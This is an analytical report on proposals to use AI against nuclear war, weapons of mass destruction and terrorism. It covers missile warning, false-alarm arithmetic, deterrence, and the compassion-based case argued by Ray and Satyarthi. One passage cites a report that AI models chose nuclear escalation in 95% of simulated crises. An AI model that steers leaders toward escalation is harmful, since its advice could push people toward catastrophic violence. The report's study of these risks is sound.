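# Using AI to reduce the risks of nuclear war, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, and the argument from compassion for doing so

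## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work that once needed human judgment, such as recognising an object in a photograph or answering a question in ordinary language. Armed forces, arms-control researchers and AI companies have proposed many ways to use AI to make nuclear war less likely, prevent attacks with other weapons of mass destruction (radiological, biological and chemical), and stop terrorists. A system might tell a missile from a false radar track, or refuse to help someone who asks how to grow a dangerous virus. Most proponents justify these uses on security grounds. A smaller group of writers wants much the same from AI but gives compassion as the reason, meaning concern for another's suffering and a wish to relieve or prevent it. Their proposal, called compassionate AI, is that people should build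 AI to prevent and relieve suffering, or let that aim guide it.

### Ray's proposal

Amit Ray, an Indian author and meditation teacher with a 1993 doctorate from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, was among the first to argue for compassionate AI. The publisher of his *Compassionate Superintelligence AI 5.0* (2018) says such systems are urgently needed in a world "threatened with nuclear warfare, terrorism, corruption, rogue states and monster governments". (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.) A second blurb, under the title *Compassionate Artificial Superintelligence AI 5.0*, lists terrorism among the social problems that AI must solve, along with loneliness, corruption and inequality. The argument is roughly that mass violence causes suffering on the largest scale, so anyone who wants to prevent suffering has reason to start with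 preventing it.

Inner Light's *Compassionate Artificial Intelligence Movement* (2018) reproduces Ray's definition of compassionate AI as the study of intelligent systems in which humans and machines evolve together, with a focus on "preventing and removing the pain and sufferings of humanity and living beings". The definition specifies a purpose but no technique, so it would cover both a radar program that prevents a mistaken missile launch and a robot that helps a paralysed man to eat.

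Writers on the subject mostly have care in mind. The Inner Light article focuses on the sick, the disabled, children and the elderly. Graves and Compson, in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, want AI to aim explicitly at relieving suffering rather than pursue that goal through a proxy, and they develop this idea for health care. Kailash Satyarthi, an Indian Nobel laureate who campaigns against child labour, worries in *Beyond regulation* about children who grow up with machines for company.

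The Inner Light article has only two sentences on weapons of mass destruction. It calls such weapons in the hands of "evil forces and terrorists" one of the greatest security challenges in the world, and says that compassionate AI, with "cyber-security, intelligent drone", has a huge role in preventing such destruction. The article does not explain what the drone would look for, whose networks the cyber-security would protect, what data either would need, or how anyone could check that either worked. The publisher's description of the book lists five core technologies (AI, quantum computing, the reprogramming of cells, brain-computer interfaces and internet-connected devices) but does not connect any of them to a nuclear arsenal or a terrorist plot.

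Nor does the article count as independent support, since Inner Light publishes books by Ray and the article's only listed source is Ray's book. (One reader who reviewed Ray's book on the website Goodreads in 2018 found its concepts too vague to be of use, while most reviewers there praised it. Neither fact is worth much.)

Parts of the proposal are also in tension with each other. Inner Light warns that AI will be a big threat if people use it as a "war machine", but includes "military aid" among AI's main applications. Ray's publisher warns of biometric databases, surveillance, tracking and big-data analysis in the hands of bad governments, but police and intelligence services want these same tools for finding terrorists. So it would be a mistake to take Ray's general aim as an endorsement of every use that someone includes under it. Ray also plans to build compassion into the machine itself,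 which is different from using an ordinary machine for a compassionate end.

Others share Ray's hope that advanced AI might end war. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI, writes in its introduction *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence might end war, disease and poverty. It adds that some experts fear the creation of superintelligence could be the last event in human history.

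### The uses that security bodies, companies and researchers propose

The actual methods come from people who rarely mention compassion, and they have worked out missile warning in some detail. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, collects several ideas for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, reject false missile tracks, or detect faulty sensors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants something similar. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, calls for a system that merges live video, satellite images, radar and classified reports on space and missile threats, and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data. The request only lists requirements, however, and in it the unit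 concedes that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) names some of the companies already working on missile defence with AI, including Northrop Grumman with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI.

Using AI to advise leaders in a crisis is a newer idea. It depends on large language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and, with added tools, carry out tasks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries around the world are exploring how AI might assist human judgment in crises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tests how leading models reason about nuclear choices in its *Nuclear Decisionmaking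 Benchmark*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far nuclear forces have adopted any of this. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, counts AI integration among the Pentagon's current modernisation efforts, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues in areas such as the cyber-security of nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

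The table lists these two uses and four others. In the table, verification means checking whether a state keeps an arms-control or non-proliferation commitment, and a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "dangerous" and "harmless".

| Use | What goes in | What the system does | Who proposes or builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Infrared satellite data, radar tracks, intelligence reports | Combines sources, rejects false tracks, compares a heat signature with those of known missiles, spots faulty sensors | Defense Innovation Unit, Northrop Grumman, arms-control analysts such as Agahi |
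| Crisis advice | Accounts of the crisis, of each side's forces and statements | Summarises, predicts an opponent's reply, suggests actions | Defence and foreign ministries explore it; CSIS tests models |
| Treaty monitoring | Satellite images, camera footage from nuclear sites, trade records | Picks out changes or oddities for an inspector to examine | Nuclear inspectors, verification researchers |
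| Biological and chemical defence | Orders for synthetic DNA, questions to chatbots, disease reports, chemical sensor readings | Classifiers block or flag dangerous requests; other programs look for early signs of an outbreak or release | DNA manufacturers, AI companies, health and defence agencies |
| Finding suspects | Travel, phone and payment records, faces on camera | Matches identities, ranks people for investigation or as targets | Police, intelligence services, armed forces |
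| Countering recruitment | Posts, videos, search terms | Classifiers find propaganda for removal; other systems offer a reply or a different message | Social media companies, researchers on extremism |

### Deterrence and the second-strike force

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that attacking would make no sense. The threat works only if some of the defender's weapons, called its second-strike force, would survive the first strike. Several states keep much of this force on submarines, which are hard to find at sea. A counterforce attack targets the opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, in the hope of destroying them before the opponent can use them. As long as each side trusts its weapons to survive, neither gains by striking first, and a government that receives an alarming signal can wait, because it will still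 be able to retaliate. A government that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a proposed use. A program that helps radar operators rule out false tracks gives a government reason to wait, but one that finds submarines could take that reason away, especially if it works well. The former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss the possibility of AI making the oceans transparent in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Systems that predict a launch before it happens raise a related worry. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) connects them with "left of launch" operations, the military's term for stopping a missile before it leaves the ground, and warns that confident predictions would invite pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces.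 Other countries might see such a tool as preparation for a first strike, even if its owner sees it as early warning.

### Reporting, advising and deciding

An AI system can report, advise or decide. It reports when it describes what the data show, such as that an object is probably a missile or that a DNA order contains part of a dangerous virus. It advises when it recommends an action or predicts what an action would lead to. It decides when its output determines what happens next without a separate human judgment. In this report, delegation means letting an AI system decide in this sense.

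The software's role depends at least as much on how it is connected to people and other machines as on the software itself. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts with confidence scores that can feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With an analyst in the loop, a person examines each alert before it leads to any action. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to another machine. The alert could be identical in all three cases, so judging an assurance that a program "only provides information" requires knowing who or what receives the information.

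Governments publicly oppose letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp recall that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of these weapons. Even Peters (2026), who advocates more AI in nuclear planning in *AI in the nuclear fight* and thinks it could help to "understand escalation pathways", refuses to leave the decision to use them to a computer. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, thinks this limit gives false comfort. Waslekar writes that none of the five largest nuclear powers admits to using AI in its launch command, but calls this "true but misleading" because they use AI to detect threats and select targets.

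Waslekar has a point, at least about detection. Suppose a president has a few minutes and sees a single line of text reporting an attack with high confidence. The system has only reported, and the president formally decides, but with little time or information. Agahi raises a milder version of the same concern, that AI assessments could sway a decision without accounting for context or uncertainty. Human control therefore has to mean that a person with enough time, information and authority makes the decision.

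### How many alarms are true

Most of the uses in the table consist of raising an alarm about something rare, and the same arithmetic applies to all of them, using three quantities. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real cases that the system flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all examined cases that are real.

Suppose it examines *N* cases. Then *bN* of them are real, and it flags *sbN* of those. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those by mistake. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

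$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When the thing sought is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is nearly one, so almost every case the system examines is harmless. Even a small error rate among those harmless cases then produces more false alarms than true ones. A vendor's claim of high "accuracy" is close to useless by itself, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right almost every time.

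The ratio of true to false alarms brings out what would help:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Sensitivity cannot exceed one, so once a system catches most real cases, nearly all further improvement has to come from lowering *f*. For true alarms to outnumber false ones, *f* must be smaller than roughly *b*. Designers can usually lower *f* by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm, but the system then misses more real cases. A better way is to add a second, independent check. If the system raises an alarm only when both checks agree, their *s*/*f* ratios multiply, which is the mathematical reason for combining radar with infrared satellites. This benefit shrinks to the extent that the same cause can produce false alarms in both checks, and two programs trained on the same data may well share their mistakes.

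A system can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. An inspector who can examine each flagged photograph in a minute may prefer a list that is mostly wrong to looking at every photograph. The same share of false alarms would be intolerable in a system whose alarms led directly to an arrest or a missile launch.

These quantities have values only once we specify which event the alarm is meant to detect. Rocket launches and missile tests are fairly common, so a developer can use records of them to measure how well a program recognises a launch. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so for an attack *b* is a guess, and *s* comes from simulations and exercises whose designers had to imagine what a real attack would look like. Agahi makes the practical version of this point, that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge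 whether a launch is a genuine threat.

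## The argument from compassion to preventing mass violence

Ray and Inner Light announce an aim and leave most of the argument for it unstated. Filled in, it seems to run like this:

1. Anyone who can prevent suffering has a reason to do so.
2. Mass violence causes suffering on the largest scale.
3. Relief afterwards is inadequate.
4. AI can lower the risk of mass violence.
5. Therefore people should use AI for this purpose.

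The conclusion does not follow yet. Premise 1 gives a reason, but other reasons may outweigh it, for instance that a system would cost too much or put innocent people in prison. Premise 4 could be true even if the same system raised the risk under a different government or different orders. A proponent would have to show that a particular tool, used in a particular way, lowers the total risk by enough to justify its harms and cost. Most of the disagreement is about that. The first three premises are easier to defend, although the second and third apply much better to nuclear war than to terrorism.

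### Who suffers, and how many

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Kailash Satyarthi bases a whole programme on it, defining compassion as a force "born from feeling the suffering of others as one's own" that drives people to relieve it. In a later article, after a summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Satyarthi adds that compassion includes the courage to act before more harm occurs, which extends the idea from relief to prevention. His examples are exposing trafficking networks, predicting hunger before a famine and detecting child sexual abuse. He doesn't propose using AI against nuclear weapons or terrorists. Ray applies the reasoning to them, and it would carry over easily enough.

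Satyarthi's method applies less well to nuclear war. He wants to change the people who build AI by training them in awareness, connectedness, feeling and action, and by sending engineers to spend a month meeting children who work in mines and families who have fled wars. Engineers cannot meet the victims of a nuclear war that has not happened. The nearest substitute is the testimony of Hiroshima survivors, which campaigners against nuclear weapons have relied on for decades.

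Satyarthi also says that compassion can be measured, and his movement has produced a "Compassion Quotient" to do so. ITU's *Beyond Ethics and Regulation* (2026), the programme entry for a session at the Geneva summit, mentions a benchmark based on justice, equality, peace and sustainability. It does not explain how anyone would score a system for peace, and supporters of nuclear deterrence and supporters of disarmament would each give their own policy the highest score.

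Premise 2 is plausible for nuclear war. Granoff (2012), in *Moral, Ethical, Practical, and Spiritual Global Responsibility in the Nuclear Age*, a speech by the president of a disarmament organisation, summarises research on a war in South Asia with about 100 bombs of the Hiroshima size. The blasts and fires would kill over 20 million people at once. They would also send more than 5 million tons of soot and smoke into the upper atmosphere, lowering the planet's temperature by 1.25 to 1.5 degrees Celsius and cutting rainfall, so that harvests would suffer for more than a decade. Physicians who built on these studies estimated that over a billion people would be at risk of starvation. (At risk is not the same as dead, and the estimate depends on how much soot burning cities would really produce, which climate scientists still argue about.)

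Premise 2 is true of terrorism only if terrorists acquire something like a contagious virus or a nuclear bomb. The deadliest terrorist attacks so far, those of 11 September 2001, killed almost 3,000 people. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, or more than 3,000 every two days. Someone who ranked causes purely by the suffering they produce in an ordinary year would start with disease and poverty, or perhaps with farming if they counted animals, since Ray's definition includes all "living beings". For both nuclear war and terrorism with such weapons, the premise therefore concerns a small chance of an enormous loss.

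### Relief after a nuclear explosion

The evidence for premise 3 comes from the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross examined what it and other agencies could do for the victims of nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. In April 2010, its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that some countries had some ability to respond, but that internationally there was little capacity and no realistic, coordinated plan.

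Compassion favors preventing a nuclear attack partly because the attack would also destroy much of the help its victims need. John Hersey reported in *Hiroshima* (1946) that 1,654 of the city's 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly hurt to work, and that only six of the thirty doctors at the Red Cross hospital could function. Severe burns need weeks of intensive care, and even a rich country has specialist beds for only a small fraction of the burns that one explosion over a city would cause. Radiation would keep rescuers out of the areas where people needed them most.

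The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017, includes this finding. It states that the consequences of nuclear weapons "cannot be adequately addressed" and cross national borders, and it refers to the "unacceptable suffering" of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also lists accident and miscalculation, alongside deliberate use, as ways a weapon might detonate. No state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

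Premise 3 is weaker for smaller attacks. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. About a dozen people died and hospitals treated thousands. Antidotes, protective suits and practised ambulance crews save lives after a chemical release, so the case for funding relief is about as strong as the case for funding prevention.

Using the humanitarian case to support AI in missile warning raises a further difficulty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons calls for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons as the only way to guarantee that they are never used again. Software that better distinguishes missiles from false tracks would not reduce the number of warheads. The two aims are compatible, since disarmament would take decades and a mistaken launch could happen tomorrow. But a campaigner might reasonably worry that a government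 that feels safer with its arsenal will be slower to give it up.

### One victim and many

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued for years that people do not feel compassion in proportion to the number who suffer. If they did, a small chance of a hundred million deaths would trouble them a great deal. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), he writes that reported numbers of deaths are dry statistics that fail to produce emotion and therefore do not lead to action.

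Facing History & Ourselves' *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* describes one experiment behind this claim. People leaving a psychology study could donate up to $5 of what they had just earned to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of a girl named Rokia, and others read facts about a food crisis affecting large numbers of Africans. Those who saw Rokia's picture gave far more than those who read the facts.

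In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether the decline begins with the second person. They told 208 Swedish students about Rokia, a boy named Moussa, or both, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would be willing to give. Students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. A second group of 168 students had earned the 70 kronor and could donate real money. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. This much smaller gap is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes beforehand that adding a second child could not increase giving.

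Slovic argues that people respond emotionally to individuals but barely to numbers. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed instead that people could feel more for a crowd, but suppress the feeling because they expect it to be a burden. They call the decline the "collapse of compassion" and tested their explanation in three experiments with students at the University of North Carolina.

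In the first, 120 students saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half of them expected that the experimenters would later ask for a donation. Students who did not expect a request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt less compassion for eight than for one, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = .28, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time if there were no real effect). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that expecting a request changes how people respond to numbers than that compassion collapses as the number of victims grows.

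In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Those who scored as good at controlling their emotions on a questionnaire were less upset by larger groups, while those who scored as bad at it showed no reliable difference. In the third, Cameron and Payne had 112 students look at the photographs, telling some to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. In the second half of the minute, the students told to stay detached felt less for eight children than for one, while the others showed no reliable difference.

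Slovic and several colleagues later repeated the first of these experiments with 1,177 American adults, about ten times as many as in the original, using the same photographs and text. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög, Dickert and colleagues, 2022) reports no collapse. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned a donation. The design also had a flaw. Only 41.3% of the participants who were not told about a donation said they did not expect a request, so the two groups differed much less than Cameron and Payne had intended. Grouping participants by what they said they had expected did not reproduce the original result either.

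FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, lists one attempt to reproduce the experiment with Rokia. Maier and colleagues made that attempt in 2024 and found no effect.

The argument depends only on the claim that compassion does not rise nearly in proportion to the number of victims. It should not rely much on the stronger claim that compassion falls as victims multiply. Even the failed replication supports the weaker claim. The number of children accounted for about 2% of the variation in the compassion that Hagman and colleagues measured, and the amounts people said they would donate for one child and for eight did not differ reliably. No experiment has compared one victim with a hundred million, but it would be very surprising if compassion caught up with the number of victims over that range.

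Prevention has a further disadvantage because no one, including the people themselves, will ever know whom a better radar program saved, whereas the dead of a terrorist attack have names and photographs. A government that set its budget by strength of feeling would probably spend too much on preventing a repeat of the last attack and too little on preventing a war that has never happened. Slovic draws a similar lesson from genocide, arguing that people should look to moral argument and international law because they cannot rely on feeling. He concedes that the Genocide Convention of 1948 has not been effective.

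### Counting instead of feeling

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom distinguishes empathy, which is feeling what another person feels, from compassion, which is caring about people and wanting them to do well without necessarily sharing their pain. He argues that empathy works like a spotlight, picking out people who are near, attractive or similar to oneself, and that it is insensitive to how many people are suffering. It can also make people crueller, because someone who feels a victim's pain intensely may want to hurt whoever they believe caused it. Bloom thinks compassion should motivate people to help, but that they should decide how to help by reasoning about consequences.

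Satyarthi's February definition stresses feeling another's suffering as one's own, which on this account is empathy. Satyarthi would object, since he insists that people wrongly confuse compassion with empathy. In July he wrote of "recognising" another's suffering as our own, which is closer to Bloom's view. The difference matters in practice because a month among displaced families might make an engineer care more, but it would not help the engineer choose between two designs for a warning system.

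That choice takes arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war in any year is *p* = 0.1%, and that such a war would kill *D* = 100 million people. Then

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = p \times D = 0.001 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. An AI tool that cuts that chance by a hundredth, to 0.099%, would save 1,000 expected lives a year, and a tool that raises it by the same amount would cause 1,000 more expected deaths. Equally compassionate designers in the same laboratory could build either tool.

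The same tool can also reduce one risk and raise another. Suppose a quarter of the 0.1% annual risk comes from false alarms and the rest from deliberate attack. A new system reduces the risk from false alarms by a tenth, which saves 2,500 expected lives a year. But it also tracks the opponent's mobile missiles, and the opponent, fearing for its second-strike force, becomes quicker to fire in a crisis. If that raises the risk of deliberate attack by only a twentieth, it adds 3,750 expected deaths a year. The system then causes a net increase of 1,250 expected deaths a year, even though it works as designed.

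Nobody could learn from experience whether the system helps or harms. If the chance of war were 0.1% a year, war would occur on average once in a thousand years, so a decade of peace after the system's introduction would be almost equally likely either way. People would have to infer the effect from how the system works and how the other side would respond.

Several writers think AI in general makes these risks worse. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists says AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons. In *The World Needs Arsenals of Trust, Not Stockpiles of Fear*, an essay for the Charter for Compassion, which promotes compassion in public life, Lisagor calls AI another unknown danger. He gives no mechanism, so his remark is weak evidence by itself, but it shows that someone can start from compassion as sincerely as Ray does and reach the opposite view of premise 4.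 The inventor Ray Kurzweil is optimistic about AI, but the summary of Kurzweil (2024) in *The Promise and Peril of AI* includes the warning that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also be used to carry one out.

The same arithmetic can be used to test the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. Charity evaluators estimate that the best programmes against malaria prevent a death for a few thousand dollars. A tool that saved 1,000 expected lives a year would be as cost-effective only if it cost no more than a few million dollars a year, and military satellites cost far more than that. Defenders of the tool could answer that a nuclear war would also injure and starve survivors and might ruin later generations, and that a defence ministry would not otherwise have spent the money on mosquito nets. These are good answers, but they are claims about quantities that someone has to estimate.

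### Deterrence also claims to save lives

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, defended a limited form of deterrence in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). Nye held that a moral judgment has to weigh motives, means and consequences together, and proposed five maxims:

- Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
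- Minimise harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

His case depends on saving lives as much as the humanitarian case does. If the fear of nuclear war has prevented a third world war fought with conventional weapons, giving up the bomb could lead to more deaths than keeping it. In the illustrative numbers above, a 1% yearly chance of a conventional war that killed 50 million people would mean 500,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as from the nuclear war. Anyone who believed disarmament would create that risk should oppose it out of compassion.

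Lisagor replies that deterrence requires fallible people to be perfect, and that it organises society around fear even when it works. The first point is sound, since a 0.1% yearly chance of failure adds up to about 9.5% over a century. Deterrence therefore has to be either temporary or much safer than that. The second point identifies a real harm, but Lisagor does not weigh it against the deaths that Nye's side expects from conventional war. Granoff's sharper reply is that nobody would accept a treaty that banned smallpox as a weapon but let nine countries keep the plague to preserve the peace. A defender of deterrence can answer that nuclear weapons, unlike plague, have arguably deterred great powers.

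Compassion cannot settle whether nuclear weapons kept the peace after 1945 or merely coincided with it. The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because Nye's fourth maxim and the treaty's language on miscalculation both support reducing false alarms. The two sides would disagree about an AI tool that made a nuclear arsenal more reliable or accurate.

### Coercion in the language of care

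Didier Fassin, a French anthropologist and physician, raises a different objection. In *Humanitarian Reason*, which appeared in English in 2011, he examines how governments came to justify policy by appeal to suffering. He argues that a politics of compassion is always also a politics of inequality, because one side gives help and the other can only receive it. His best-known example is France in the 1990s, where illness came to count for more than a claim to asylum. The state increasingly gave residence permits to seriously ill foreigners who could not be treated in their home countries, while it recognised fewer and fewer people as refugees. Fassin thinks officials' concern can be sincere and still coexist with repression, and that it can make the repression harder to criticise.

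A government could easily endorse compassionate AI, which commits it to nothing, and still buy a surveillance system to fight terrorism. Satyarthi urged leaders to embrace compassionate AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that the same summit produced no concrete commitments against practices such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. Satyarthi agrees that regulation is necessary, but says it is not enough.

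A defender of compassionate AI can correctly reply that any moral language can serve as a cover, including the language of security and rights, and that this is no reason to stop caring about suffering. But since the language of compassion can be a cover too, a project should not be judged more leniently for using it. A face-recognition network needs the same evidence that it works, and the people it misidentifies have the same claim to a remedy, whether its sponsor speaks of compassion or national defence.

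### Suspects and enemies

Concern for others' suffering extends to people on the other side of a conflict. The phrase "evil forces" in the Inner Light article seems to make an exception, but the article's first principle is that nobody should deny people freedom and comfort "at any cost", which would rule out arresting anyone if taken literally.

On a more workable reading, the suffering of suspects and enemies counts as much as anyone else's. Force can still be justified to stop an attack, but their suffering is a reason to use no harsher force than necessary and to avoid mistakes. An innocent person whom a system flags may be searched, lose a job or spend a night in a cell, and false alarms may well outnumber true ones. An agency that counts only the attacks it prevents will set a lower threshold for an alarm than one that also counts these harms.

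Deterrence is hardest to justify under this reading, because it threatens millions of people who have no say in what their government does. Granoff quotes George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, on the readiness to use nuclear weapons against people "whose guilt or innocence is not for us to establish". Nye's third maxim, which is to limit harm to innocent people, only partly answers this objection, because weapons this powerful make such harm hard to limit.

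### Whether the word adds anything

A sceptic may suspect that compassion no longer plays a part in the argument, since an official who simply wanted to reduce harm would use the same estimates, thresholds and comparison with malaria. This seems right for someone who already counts everyone's suffering equally. Compassion might explain why that person makes the effort, but it would not change the figures.

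However, the people who buy these systems mostly do not count harm that way. Armed forces and intelligence services exist to protect their own populations, so a tool that makes their country safer by making a rival more frightened can look like a success until the rival reacts. An official who took compassion seriously would consider the rival's civilians and wrongly accused travellers from the beginning.

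## Missile warning and time to decide

Supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both want fewer false alarms. False alarms are most dangerous in missile-warning systems, because a leader who believes the warning may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI might make warnings more accurate or give people more time to examine them. How much it would help depends on where in the warning process errors arise and how a government uses the extra time.

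### From launch to decision

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, describes how a missile warning reaches the US president. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within seconds of launch and track the missile while they burn. Ground radars detect it once it rises above their horizon. Staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, weigh both sets of data against intelligence about the political and military situation. They pass their assessment up the chain of command to the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons.

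Before retaliating, the United States requires two kinds of source to confirm a ballistic missile, a rule that military planners call dual phenomenology. The rule relies on satellites and radars rarely making the same mistake. Sunlight on a cloud can register as heat on an infrared sensor, but it won't produce a radar echo moving at several kilometres a second.

Sankaran puts a missile's flight time at 8 to 35 minutes, depending on its trajectory. A missile from a silo on another continent takes about half an hour, while one from a submarine near the coast may take ten minutes or less. Detection, assessment, the president's decision and the launch must all fit into that time. Suppose detection and assessment take five minutes, reaching the president and advisers takes another five, and sending the order and launching takes ten. That leaves the president about ten minutes to decide how to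 respond to the land-based missile, and none if a submarine-launched missile arrives in ten.

This deadline applies only to a government that wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Missiles in silos might not survive to be fired later, but a second-strike force at sea could retaliate hours or days after the attack. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought that under such time pressure a leader would do little more than endorse the sensor readings.

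### Where AI would come in

The most developed proposals aim to reject false signals. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In 2021, three Chinese researchers proposed a related method that combines several scans. The program predicts where a moving object should appear next and looks for it in that area, called the "prediction gate". A real missile keeps appearing there, while random noise seldom does.

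Predicting a missile's trajectory also shows where it is likely to land. This takes little AI for an ordinary ballistic missile, because gravity largely determines its path after its engines stop. Machine learning would help more with weapons that manoeuvre, but developers have fewer recorded flights of these weapons to train it on.

To combine data from different sensors, the Defense Innovation Unit wants software that continuously updates its models of how each weapon performs. It also requires "data provenance", a record of where each piece of information came from. In 1979, such a record would have mattered more than any improvement in recognising missiles.

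Some companies want to give earlier warning by detecting preparations for a launch. The New Republic reports that Ambient, a product of the American firm Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78%, or about 19 wrong predictions a day. It is hard to judge this record without knowing what the predictions were about, or how often someone without the software would have been right. Rhombus officials give a better example, if their account is correct. They say that when India and Pakistan were in a crisis, the firm helped to calm it by spotting activity on Pakistan's bases that observers might have misread as a step towards using nuclear weapons.

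Predicting a nuclear attack is much harder than predicting a missile test. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that there are no data on what precedes a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They add that a country preparing to strike first may look much like a country preparing to retaliate because it fears a first strike. More satellite images would not necessarily distinguish the two, because they differ in what their leaders intend.

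Defending the warning network against intruders is probably the safest use of AI. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025) describes a pilot project to monitor the networks of US nuclear command and control, using AI among other tools to detect intrusions and respond in time. A false alarm about an intrusion wastes only an afternoon of some technicians' time, provided that the software cannot shut down a working warning link by itself.

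Sankaran doubts that AI will make the American warning system much faster or better, as it already automates a great deal. In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a network of 24 computerised command centres that tracked Soviet bombers and cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. Intercontinental missiles made it obsolete, since they could destroy the centres before the first bomber arrived.

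### What nuclear forces say they plan

Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Taken literally, "informing" would cover a program that discards tracks before any operator looks at them, but Cotton did not explain how the rule would apply to such a program. He also asked for more data scientists and spoke of opportunities to move "toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work had yet to be done.

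AI has remained part of the modernisation effort under his successor, Correll. Senior officers on Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, also want AI to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026). Speed is easier to justify in missile defence, because firing at a false track usually wastes only an interceptor, whereas launching a nuclear missile because of one could start a war. But the same sensors can inform both kinds of decision, so software that a contractor tunes for fast interception could influence a nuclear decision.

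China publishes less about its plans, so outsiders mostly infer them from military textbooks and technical papers. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China wants to be able to launch before an enemy's first warhead explodes and probably lacks a firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. Unlike American analysts, the writers worried mainly about missing an attack. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

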